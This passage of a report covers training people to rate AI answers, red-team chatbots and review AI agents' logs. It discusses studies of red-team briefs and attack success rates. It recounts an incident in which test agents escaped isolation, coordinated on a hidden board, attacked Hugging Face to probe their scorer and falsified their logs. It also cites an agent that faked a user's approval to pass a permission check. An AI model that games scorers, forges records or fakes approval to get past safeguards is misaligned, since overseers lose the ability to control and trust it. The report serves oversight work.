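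The principle covers the new answer, but the rater has more to work out. She has to realise that "I checked the database" is a claim about a source, and she needs access to the record. Two raters who both notice that the claim is made up might also deduct different amounts. The worked example settles how much to deduct, but it helps only if the rater notices that the new answer is similar. In the experiments with the general and the tumour, people often missed such similarities without a hint.

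Good guidelines can therefore use all three. They start with the principle and its reason, then give the rule as the current way of applying it. The examples should include the invented paper, the invented database check and a sound answer that cites a real recent paper.

Research on training AI models offers an analogy for explaining the reasons behind guidelines. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts to stop a Claude model from choosing unethical ways to reach its goals in fictional tests. Training it on similar cases in which an AI behaved well reduced the bad choices from 22% to 15%. When the answers in those cases also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which an AI advised people on their own dilemmas, worked equally well, and it did better than the similar cases on a separate, broader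 assessment.

Kutasov and colleagues think that teaching reasons and showing good behaviour together works best. Claude had also rewritten the advice to improve it, so the reasons weren't the only difference, and without that rewriting the rate was 19%. The result also comes from a language model learning from thousands of texts, not from people reading guidelines. It is a good reason to try the same comparison with raters, but it isn't evidence about them.

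### Do principles make raters disagree?

One objection to principles is that raters will interpret them differently. The Twitter experiment seems to support this, since people given a short definition agreed far less than those given detailed criteria. If half of a company's raters give the ibuprofen answer a 2 and the other half give it a 4, the reward model is trained on conflicting scores. Agreement also matters for fairness when an employer uses it to decide which raters to keep.

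But the short definition was not much like a principle with a reason and examples. It didn't explain what counted as abusive, and the raters had no practice or discussion. Detailed guidelines can also be built around principles, so the experiment is stronger evidence for detail than for rules.

Inspections of Australian nursing homes provide some evidence that people can apply broad principles consistently. In 1987 the Australian government introduced 31 standards, including respect for residents' dignity and a "homelike environment". Braithwaite and Braithwaite expected these to be hopelessly unreliable. They had an experienced nurse inspect each of 50 homes at the same time as the official team, without discussing the standards. The nurse and the team gave the same rating for homelike environment in 88% of homes, and in 94% after comparing notes. Their total scores for each home had a reliability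 of 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

The researchers concluded that the Australian standards were far more reliable than the detailed American rules. The homes met only 18 of the 31 standards on average, so high ratings everywhere don't explain the agreement between inspectors. However, the 0.93 figure is for totals, in which disagreements about individual standards can cancel out. The researchers also doubted that inspectors from different states would agree so well.

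The official teams also had much better conditions than raters have on most projects. They spent an average of six and a half hours in each home, then discussed what they had found. Raters with five minutes and no colleagues to talk to will probably agree less about a broad principle. Practice with a shared standard, as in frame-of-reference training, could make up some of the difference. When a company mainly wants consistency, as it might for tone, a detailed rule may be better.

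Raters can also agree on a label for different reasons. In *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024), two people decided which of 12 guidelines applied to each of 200 news sentences. The researchers then converted each choice into a label, subjective or objective. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two people's labels scored 0.46 on the first hundred sentences and 0.58 on the second, while their choices of guideline scored only 0.29 and 0.39. Raters who reach the same verdict for different reasons may stop agreeing when a new model's answers satisfy one reason but not the other.

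Raters can also agree and still be wrong, so a fair comparison of the rule with the principle must measure accuracy too, using answers whose faults are already known. No experiment described here has done this with raters and a new model.

### Keeping guidelines up to date

Even well-written guidelines need revising, because people find out what they want partly by looking at answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. In the study, software developers grading a model's outputs kept changing their criteria as they read. Replacing the model can change the criteria again, so a company should expect to revise its guidelines after raters have seen a new model's first few hundred answers.

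Common advice on writing guidelines only partly covers how to make them outlast a model version. Masakhane's *Training and Guidelines*, a guide for people who label text, recommends clear definitions, positive and negative examples, unusual cases and practice rounds until raters agree well enough. It doesn't mention putting dates on advice or removing it later.

Hard cases are the best source of revisions. For each one, the log should include the answer, the model version, the form the rater used, the rater's verdict and reason, and the final decision. In the nursing homes, about half of the disagreements arose because inspectors collected different information, and half because they interpreted a standard differently. Separating these causes in the log will show whether raters need a better way to check or a clearer instruction.

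Each tip should have a date and name the fault that its cue stands for. The old advice about recent papers might look like this:

- Principle: give credit for a source only after confirming that it supports the claim.
- Current tip: check papers from the past two years first.
- Fault: the model invents references, especially recent ones.
- Evidence: an audit of the model without web search, 3 March 2026.
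- Review: 3 June 2026, or when the model changes.

At the review, someone has to check a random sample of the new model's answers, including those without the cue. Suppose that 50 of 200 sampled answers cite a recent paper, and that six of those 50 contain an invented source, as do 18 of the other 150. Both rates are 12%, so the tip no longer helps raters decide where to look, though the fault is still common. The company should keep the principle and move the tip to a dated archive, where it may help explain old ratings. With only 50 answers that cite recent papers, the true rate for such answers could be from about 6% to 24%, so a larger sample would be worthwhile if the tip saves raters a lot of time.

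Separating tips from principles also makes revisions less work. The *Text Annotation Handbook* (2023) warns that anyone who changes the guidelines late in a project has to correct all the earlier labels to match. A new principle changes what a score of 2 means, but a new tip about where to look doesn't, so after adding a tip, the old scores may only need spot checks for faults that raters missed. Giving the two kinds of revision separate version numbers would let raters see at once whether they need to relearn how to score or just read a new tip.

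The method that Ruggeri and colleagues tested can reduce some of the relabelling. Because raters record which guideline applies to each item, the company can later change the label attached to that guideline without having the items judged again. For example, if raters had recorded "gives a dose without a source", the company could treat that as a minor fault this year and a serious one next year. This works only for distinctions the guidelines already made when the items were rated, so it couldn't identify false claims about database checks in ratings made before the guidelines mentioned them. The method also took raters about 150 minutes per hundred sentences, compared with 60 for ordinary labels, so a company might use it only for disputed answers and for the first few weeks of a new model.

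## What should red-teamers learn besides today's attacks?

Unlike raters, who judge answers they are given, red-teamers have to come up with the questions, and many of the tricks they learn stop working once developers hear about them. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports that one manager in China told red-teamers to use their imaginations, because if a trick was already online, "the engineers would have fixed it already". The certificate from Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming & AI Security Masterclass* is valid for only a year.

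The manager was too optimistic. Old tricks can become more effective again, as unverified claims of authorization did with Mythos 5.1, so red-teamers still need to know them. They also need a starting point for testing a new model when nobody knows which attacks work on it.

### From open briefs to paid experts

Anthropic's early red-teamers had very little preparation. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic asked 324 people in the United States, nearly all from Amazon Mechanical Turk, to "make the AI behave badly" in short conversations. They received a few suggested topics and instructions to be creative, avoid obvious swearing and stick to one topic per attack. Before each attack, they wrote a short description of their plan. After each message they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their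 own success from 0 to 4.

As in Anthropic's other early work, the researchers did not define "harmful". They used the workers' choices to train a reward model, so the workers' own ideas of harm influenced later models. The project collected 38,961 attacks, but about 50 people carried out roughly 80% of them, so even a large collection can reflect the ideas of a small group.

Later exercises have recruited many other kinds of people. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 using people and 190 automated. The Korean university KAIST recruited people who had experienced stereotypes about provincial universities, paid them $38 for a session of less than an hour on those stereotypes, and gave them cards with hints on strategy. Another project paid cybersecurity professionals $2,000 to test computer systems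 for ten hours. It told them to work as they would for a client, look for serious weaknesses first, and ask permission before doing anything likely to cause more harm than it was worth.

Competitions offer prize money and attract larger groups, sometimes more than a thousand people. At least one gave no points for attacks that took too many turns. Such a rule rewards efficiency but discourages people from looking for faults that appear only in long conversations.

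### What the courses cover

Professional courses differ greatly in how much time they spend on attacks. Graduate School USA's *AI Red Teaming and Assurance Course (Self-Paced)*, for government staff, covers techniques in one of its six modules. Hack The Box's *AI Red Teamer*, made with Google for security professionals, devotes eight of its twelve modules to particular families of attack, such as manipulating a model's instructions or tampering with its training data. SANS's *SEC536* is a three-day course in which every lab involves finding or exploiting weaknesses.

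| Course | Attack techniques | Planning, evidence and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate School USA | 1 of 6 modules | 3 of 6 modules |
| Hack The Box | 149 of 230 sections (65%) | No separate module |
| SANS | 15 of 15 labs | No separate lab |

The shares are only a rough guide, because modules differ in length and security professionals may have learned to plan and report elsewhere. SANS, for example, recommends taking a course on testing methods first. SANS also teaches how models process text and why they can't reliably separate instructions from data, which will probably stay useful longer than any single attack. Graduate School USA has the opposite weakness, because its students assess example prompts but have no lab for attacking a system. Someone could finish the course able to plan a test but not carry it out.

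Some providers put more weight on ordinary computer security. In OffSec's *Introducing the AI Red Teaming Upskill Program* (2026), four of the six stages cover subjects such as web applications and cloud systems, and only the last two cover AI, though learners can skip stages by passing a placement test. Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice*, taught by Microsoft, also covers ordinary software flaws, along with flaws specific to AI and harms to people. This makes sense because a chatbot is usually part of a larger system, and changing the model doesn't fix a badly protected database. But a syllabus can't show whether graduates find more faults, especially in later models.

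### How the brief changes what an attacker finds

Red-teamers usually start from a written brief. Feffer and colleagues identified thirteen ways in which these briefs differ. Four concern the text: how specific it is about the risk, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The other nine are the expertise required, the system under attack, the permitted actions, the attacker's role, the method of judging success, the format for results, the time and other limits, whether people work at the same time, and the incentives.

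The researchers then tested how much the text matters. They took five real briefs, from Anthropic (the 2022 one), Meta, KAIST, the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each brief for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed asked for instructions for making a particular poison.

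A small AI model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set and improved them with a standard automatic method. The researchers tried every attack on five target models, and 20,812 of the 22,500 attempts gave usable results. Another AI model scored each reply out of 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the brief | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
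| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Detail about the risk | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |

All four features were statistically significant, though the evidence was weakest for definitions. The main patterns also appeared when the researchers used a more powerful commercial model as the attacker or the target.

The attackers in these results were AI models, and people may respond differently, so the results don't mean that a company should replace its red-teamers' definitions with examples. Examples might help human red-teamers get started but also narrow what they try, since people who wrote test questions from examples tended to copy the examples' wording.

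The researchers also relied on existing differences between briefs, rather than adding examples or definitions to some and leaving them out of others. Only Anthropic's and the UK institute's briefs had examples, and only Meta's and the UK institute's had definitions. The UK brief is in both pairs, so the gap between 21.7% and 15.1% must come from the other two. If each brief produced about the same number of usable attacks, those based on Anthropic's succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than those based on Meta's. But these two briefs also differ in other ways that could have contributed to both results. For instance, Anthropic's encouraged open questions on sensitive topics, while Meta's limited messages to 30 words.

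Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives an attacker something to imitate, while a definition draws a boundary and may provoke refusals. Even if definitions do lower the success rate, they may still improve a brief, because they can steer people away from easy successes that don't matter. Suppose a bus company wants red-teamers to test a chatbot that answers passengers' questions. If the brief is only to make it misbehave, they might succeed in 19 attempts out of 100, mostly by getting it to swear or write rude poems. If the brief defines harm as leaving a passenger stranded, injured or overcharged, they might succeed in only 15, but the company would learn more from those.

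The choice of harm had a larger effect than most changes in wording. Switching from one kind of harm to another typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for switching target models. Both figures are approximate because they come from only three harms and five models. Going from medium to high detail raised the success rate from 16.0% to 22.7% for psychological harm, but lowered it from 13.1% to 12.5% for physical harm. If an exercise finds few faults of some kind, the red-teamers may not have tried to elicit them.

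### What practitioners say about the work

Interviews suggest that many red-teamers take their definitions of harm from the collections of attacks they reuse. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse such collections. Ten reused existing collections, often with the definitions of harm that came with them, and rarely questioned those definitions. One who did question them removed 100 requests about copyright because he disagreed with their labels.

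All 22 had a background in computer science, and none had red-teamed with experts from other fields. Nineteen tested only single messages, although some knew that a model might refuse a request at first and grant it later in a conversation. Most of the 22 were academics, so company teams may have a wider mix of skills. But *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) reports that most employees who do this work know little about language, culture, history, law or ethics.

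Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, more than half of whom had less than a year's experience. They describe four steps in red-teaming: suggest what could go wrong, design tests, run them, and propose fixes. Often someone else had already suggested what could go wrong. One expert received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. When asked whom the work was meant to protect, participants gave vague and varied answers, from teenagers to "only consumers" of the company's shopping site.

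Some of the problems had little to do with the red-teamers' skill. In 11 cases, red-teaming began only after the software had been built, when serious changes would be expensive. One team found a way into the systems behind a weather-forecasting tool, and its managers ordered it to stop. In another project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. Teaching red-teamers to explain why a fault matters can't guarantee that managers will delay a launch.

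### Skills that don't depend on a particular attack

The studies suggest six skills that should remain useful when the attacks change, and the bus company's chatbot can illustrate all six. Its red-teamer might begin by writing down who could be harmed and how: "A passenger travelling alone at night misses the last bus because the chatbot gave her the wrong time." The red-teamer then knows what to look for and when a test has succeeded. The vague answers in the Chinese interviews suggest that many red-teamers never write down such a harm. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that success rates mean little without a precise account of what counts as success, which requests the attacker tries and under what conditions.

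She also needs to plan what to cover. She could list four groups of passengers, such as wheelchair users and tourists, three kinds of question and two languages. That makes 24 combinations, and she would probably learn more from asking ten questions on each than from trying 240 versions of one trick. The case for planning is fairly strong, since the choice of harm mattered so much in the simulated attacks and a few people carried out most of the attacks on Anthropic's early models. Language can matter too. When a practitioner asked a model whether long phone use would damage his eyes, it replied sarcastically in English that going blind now would save trouble later, but in Chinese it told him not to worry.

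Next she needs a hypothesis, which is a specific guess about why the chatbot might fail. She suspects that it uses the ordinary timetable when a passenger names a holiday instead of giving the date. To test this, she asks 20 questions about travelling on named holidays and the same 20 about ordinary days. If the chatbot gives the wrong time for 14 of the holiday questions and one of the ordinary-day questions, she has probably found a weakness that will affect many passengers. If she had asked only about holidays, she couldn't have told whether the chatbot was bad at holidays or at timetables in general.

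Military red-teaming trained people in this kind of thinking long before chatbots existed. Majumdar and colleagues describe a US Army programme that taught officers to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, and argue that AI red-teaming has lost this purpose by focusing on flaws in models. They argue from history and don't test whether the training works. Anthropic's workers wrote down a plan before each attack, but the researchers didn't compare them with people who hadn't written one.

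A finding can be hard to reproduce because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Some practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had attacks that worked once and then failed. Suppose a chatbot makes a mistake in 10% of conversations. If a red-teamer repeats her question three times, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that she won't see the mistake again, and she may wrongly dismiss it. She would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it again.

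Repetition can also make a rare fault look common. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − 0.95^k

An attack that works one time in 20 has a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 independent attempts. If a red-teamer reports only that "the attack worked", the fault could therefore affect almost every conversation or one in 20. Red-teamers should be taught to report how many attempts succeeded and how many failed, along with the exact wording, the model version and the settings. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the method of counting repeated attempts can greatly change a published success rate.

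She must then judge how serious the fault is. A wrong time at noon may delay a passenger by 20 minutes, while a wrong time for the last bus could leave the passenger stranded. Some alarming replies are harmless, such as when a chatbot agrees to a dangerous request but invents instructions that wouldn't work. Practitioners told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that they struggled with such cases, and one said that only professionals could judge some of them. Graduate School USA teaches students to rank faults by their effects rather than their technical complexity. By that standard, a wrong bus time can matter more than a clever trick that makes the chatbot swear.

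Knowing the people affected helps with all of this. A bus driver would know that the last bus often leaves from a different stop, and a wheelchair user would know which stops she can't use. Expertise in the field may not be enough. In one of the Chinese projects, psychologists helped design a therapy chatbot, but users grew impatient with the long questionnaires that work in clinics. Another red-teamer's company surveyed older people and learned that a single false AI warning could destroy their trust in the technology. A red-teamer can't belong to every group, so she should learn when to ask someone from the group affected.

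None of these studies taught the skills to one group of red-teamers and compared that group with an untrained one. They are good evidence that the gaps exist and some evidence that they affect results, but they don't show that a course would close the gaps.

### Why not teach the attacks and automate the rest?

A trainer could object that red-teamers find faults now by using current attacks. Someone who plans carefully but knows no attacks may find nothing and wrongly report that the system is safe. The simulated attacks support this objection. Feffer and colleagues first tried the prompts as the attacker had written them from the briefs, and they failed. The prompts began to work only after being refined with a known attack method.

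The objection also says that AI will soon do everything else. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes human testing as slow, expensive and inconsistent. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), AI models attacked a deliberately vulnerable computer system 400 times. They typically found a way in after about 30 seconds, and the most reliable model fully exploited the system in 85% of its runs. Each run cost well under a dollar, so a company could repeat a test 100 times, which few human red-teamers would have the patience to do.

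Both points are good reasons to teach current attacks and automated tools. Each attack should come with a date and an explanation, as the tips in rating guidelines should, so red-teamers know which ones to retest when the model changes. But automation is a reason to spend less time practising attacks by hand, because an AI system can already try thousands of variations.

AI may well learn to plan tests and judge severity too. In the simulated attacks, one AI model rewrote the briefs and another judged the results. But people had chosen the harms and the rule for success, and those choices affected what the attackers found. In the experiment with the vulnerable computer system, the researchers knew in advance what a successful break-in would look like. The bus company won't know what counts as a successful attack until someone decides which mistakes matter to its passengers.

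It is hard to say how much human red-teamers still add. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that people in open competitions vary greatly in skill and that automated attackers may make orders of magnitude more attempts, so simply comparing success rates can mislead. Ren and colleagues found that 11 of 15 red-teamers wanted help from automated tools but avoided the ones available, partly because they were inaccurate. Those interviews date from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the tools of late 2026.

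One person they interviewed had already found a useful way to divide the work. He needed a lot of convincing misinformation to test a system, but good examples were scarce, so he had ChatGPT rewrite each one in many ways. His whole team adopted the method. The bus company's red-teamer could do the same with her holiday question and use the time she saves to ask drivers and passengers what else goes wrong.

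## What do reviewers of AI agents need to learn?

A safety reviewer gets a record of what an agent has already done and has to work out whether anything went wrong, unlike a red-teamer, who provokes a fault and so knows roughly where it will appear.

The agent that claimed a user's approval to get past a permission check would get a high score from a rater who saw only the software it repaired. The fault is in one of several hundred steps, and some of the evidence is in the log of a second agent it started.

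The reviewer may also see the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. This reasoning doesn't always match what determined the model's behaviour, so she has to check it against the agent's actions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, when about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how three outside researchers tried to reconstruct what happened. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

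The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to share a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers had a copy of the board and about 1,300 agents' logs, including their chains of thought. Many logs were millions of tokens long. A million tokens takes about 50 hours to read, so one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 logs of even a million tokens each.

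The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

- Which models were involved?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

A reviewer who assumes that an agent understood its test may struggle to explain why it acted as it did. In this case, each agent had to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into its target. Many of the tasks were impossible by the permitted route, and the agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they expected the automatic scorer to check their logs and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. METR concluded that most of them joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal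 the answers. OpenAI had not set up that log check, so the cheat they already had would probably have worked without the attack.

The evidence about motive is less clear than that conclusion suggests. An AI system labelled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. But the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and the researchers didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

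To study coordination, the researchers traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 logs, nine agents had received work that led back to it. The researchers at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

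Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," one wrote. A reviewer who read only that agent's actions would see it ruin its own task for no apparent reason. Other agents had urged it to go ahead in their messages.

### What the investigators could not settle

The researchers found plenty of reasoning about how to fool the automatic scorer and very little about how to fool people. They can't be sure this finding is complete, because some agents had learned to falsify the record of their actions. In one log, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The first search for deception missed such cases, and a later, more specific search found them in at least 96 logs, or about 7%. All were obvious, small-scale tests, but a well-made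 forgery would have been harder to find.

Missing logs were a more ordinary problem. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so logs by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much these covered, the researchers picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could find the agent for only three of them. OpenAI searched again, found six, and later estimated from a larger sample that the logs covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

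OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 logs, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. This time the researchers traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author. Since only one message was untraced, the logs probably cover about 95% or more of all messages. The new logs substantially changed the researchers' account, and they discovered the falsified records only after getting these logs.

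The researchers also had to rely on AI systems for most of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but it left a large amount of data out of one chart and invented differences between two sets of logs. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst suggested that the behaviour might be less worrying because other agents had approved it.

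About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but is not confident it would have noticed. The researchers believe a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's mistakes, but nobody had that much time.

OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove confidential information from the report, though METR notes where it thinks an important passage is missing. The agreed questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants investigations to cover such questions too, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

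### Can people learn to read a model's reasoning?

Many of the agents at Hugging Face acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Reviewers can't count on reasoning being this easy to interpret. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested whether people could read a model's reasoning about a harmful request and predict whether it would refuse. One model, for example, noted that a request was illegal and that it shouldn't answer, then gave the instructions anyway.

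Seven graduate students in computer science judged 60 cases. Some of them could first study 100 examples labelled with the outcome, and the others got only instructions and a description of what refusals look like. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines precision (the share of answers marked safe that really were safe) with recall (the share of safe answers that the person found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

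F1 is useful when one outcome is much rarer than the other. If 15 of the 60 answers are safe, someone who marks every answer unsafe is 75% accurate, but her F1 is zero because she has found no safe answers. If she instead marks 20 answers as safe and is right about ten, her precision is 50%, her recall is 67%, and her F1 is 0.57. If she is right about only nine, her F1 falls to 0.51.

The students who had seen the examples did worse. Their F1 was reportedly 0.52, compared with 0.57 for the others, a difference of about one answer in this illustration. They also agreed with one another less, with a score of reportedly 0.29 compared with 0.50. On agreement measures like kappa, 0 usually means agreement no better than chance.

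This doesn't show that training harms reviewers. If the seven students were split as evenly as possible, one group had only three people, so one unusual person would affect two of the three pairs whose agreement the researchers can compare. The two groups might also have differed before anyone saw an example. And the students had many examples to study rather than a course with explanations and feedback. One said it would have taken 20 hours to study them properly.

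The students' interviews are more useful than their scores. Chan and colleagues concluded from them that the students had picked up on surface features, such as the length of the reasoning and transition words that had nothing to do with safety. These cues are again model-specific, and the students had apparently found them without help. A trainer who hands out labelled logs should therefore explain which step matters in each one, and include both long and short logs with each label.

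GPT-4.1 also did worse than a very simple program that learned from the same 100 examples but used the model's internal activity instead of its words. The models studied were small open ones whose developers had taught them to reason without further safety training, so the result may not hold for the best models of late 2026. But it suggests that some failures to predict behaviour come from the text itself, and that reading more carefully would not fix them.

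### Looking for something that is almost never there

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects, a task modelled on baggage screening. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, and they were quicker to decide that there was nothing to find.

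Airports deal with this by using software that adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. She gets more practice and feedback than real weapons would provide, and her employer can estimate how often she misses weapons. Wolfe and colleagues found in a 2007 study that short periods of searching with frequent targets and feedback helped people catch rare targets afterwards.

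A reviewer who reads 100 logs a day would see a fault that occurs once in 10,000 logs about once every five months. If her employer added one faulty log a day, she would see about 100 planted faults over the same period. Reading a log is slower and more deliberate than glancing at a picture, so the effect of rarity may be larger or smaller than in Wolfe's experiments. The planted logs also have to look real, or she will learn to recognise the planted ones.

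Her score is also only a rough estimate. If she finds 14 of 20 planted faults, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The score covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant, so she might become excellent at spotting false claims of approval and still overlook an agent that has edited its own log.

### Approving by habit

Some people oversee an agent as it works by approving or refusing each risky action. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But someone who almost always clicks "yes" gets little practice at saying no, and no one can tell from the click whether she read the request.

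Experience seems to change how people supervise AI agents. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often. They may have stopped checking every step and started watching for signs of trouble, which works only if they can recognise those signs.

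People can still over-trust AI after a fairly long training course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, and the others about 85%. The study didn't include untrained doctors, who might have done worse still.

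People may learn to check automated advice better by seeing it fail than by being warned that it can. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, people supervised a simulated life-support system with help from an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail, though even they didn't check everything. This suggests giving reviewers of agents practice logs with an incorrect AI-written summary and letting them discover the mistake themselves.

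### What European law requires

*Article 26* of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The organisations must also keep the systems' automatically generated logs for at least six months, if they control those logs.

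The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system's maker to enable these people to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They should also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. The doctors in Pakistan and the students who learned about rating biases without rating any better give us reason to doubt that awareness is enough.

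These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because technical standards were late. Only one of the planned standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

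Companies that make or use AI systems of any kind already have a weaker duty. They must take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the amended law doesn't require them to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The rules on high-risk systems depend on a system's purpose, so they probably wouldn't cover someone at an AI company who reads logs from an internal test. The list in Article 26 is still useful to her employer. A course can provide training and help with competence, but only managers can give her the authority to stop an agent.

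### Habits a reviewer can practise

Four habits follow from this evidence, which comes from an investigation and from research on related tasks. None of these studies taught the habits to reviewers and measured the result.

One skill reviewers need is reconstructing events from the agent's actions before reading its explanation. For the software repair, the reviewer would list each important command, its result and any message from the user, in order. She would see the blocked command and the second agent before she read that "the user has approved this". Raters who checked Gemini's answers did worse when they saw an AI's reasoning for a wrong verdict, so reading the agent's explanation first could plausibly mislead reviewers too.

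Reviewers may have to work out the order of events. The logs from the Hugging Face incident didn't include times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the clock, then checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Because an agent may have falsified its log, reviewers should look for evidence outside it. If the log records that the software passed its tests, they can rerun the tests.

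Next, she should keep several explanations open until something in the evidence separates them. For the disputed approval, she might write down these:

| Possible explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The user did approve the command | An approval in the user's own words, before the command ran |
| The agent misread the user | An ambiguous message, such as "do whatever it takes" |
| Another agent gave the approval | A message from that agent, which the first one attributed to the user |
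| The agent made it up to finish the job | No such message, and earlier reasoning that it needed permission |
| Part of the log is missing | Gaps in the sequence, or replies to messages that aren't there |

The last two are easy to confuse. Many of the Hugging Face logs had small gaps, often because an agent's computing environment had reset. In its reasoning, one agent mentioned messages it had sent but had no memory of sending. A reviewer who assumed that agents had invented every approval missing from the logs would wrongly accuse some of them.

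She also needs a rule for choosing which logs to read, or she will tend to pick the ones that look interesting. A random sample works well for measuring common faults but will probably miss very rare ones. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 logs, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including it. A targeted search finds more rare faults but misses those it wasn't designed to catch, as OpenAI's first selection did.

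It is better to search the logs for signs of trouble and also read a random sample of the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 logs, and a permission check blocked the agent in 500 of them. The reviewer reads all 500, plus 200 chosen at random from the other 9,500. If she finds four serious faults among the 200, there are probably around 190 in the logs her search left out, and she needs a better search.

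Finally, a reviewer should pass on her doubts before she has resolved them. Suppose a second opinion takes an hour, and missing a serious fault would lead to about 50 hours of repairs. Asking is then worth the time whenever she thinks the chance of such a fault is above 2%. Her note should name the steps that worry her, the explanations she can't rule out and the records that would help decide between them. The researchers at OpenAI did much the same when they reported that their logs were incomplete and listed the data they needed.

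Few reviewers will escalate a case they can't resolve if their employer counts it as a failure, just as few raters choose "unsure" when it pays less than a confident guess. An employer can test for this by planting some logs with insufficient evidence and giving full marks to reviewers who escalate them.

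## What would a lasting curriculum contain, and how could it be tested?

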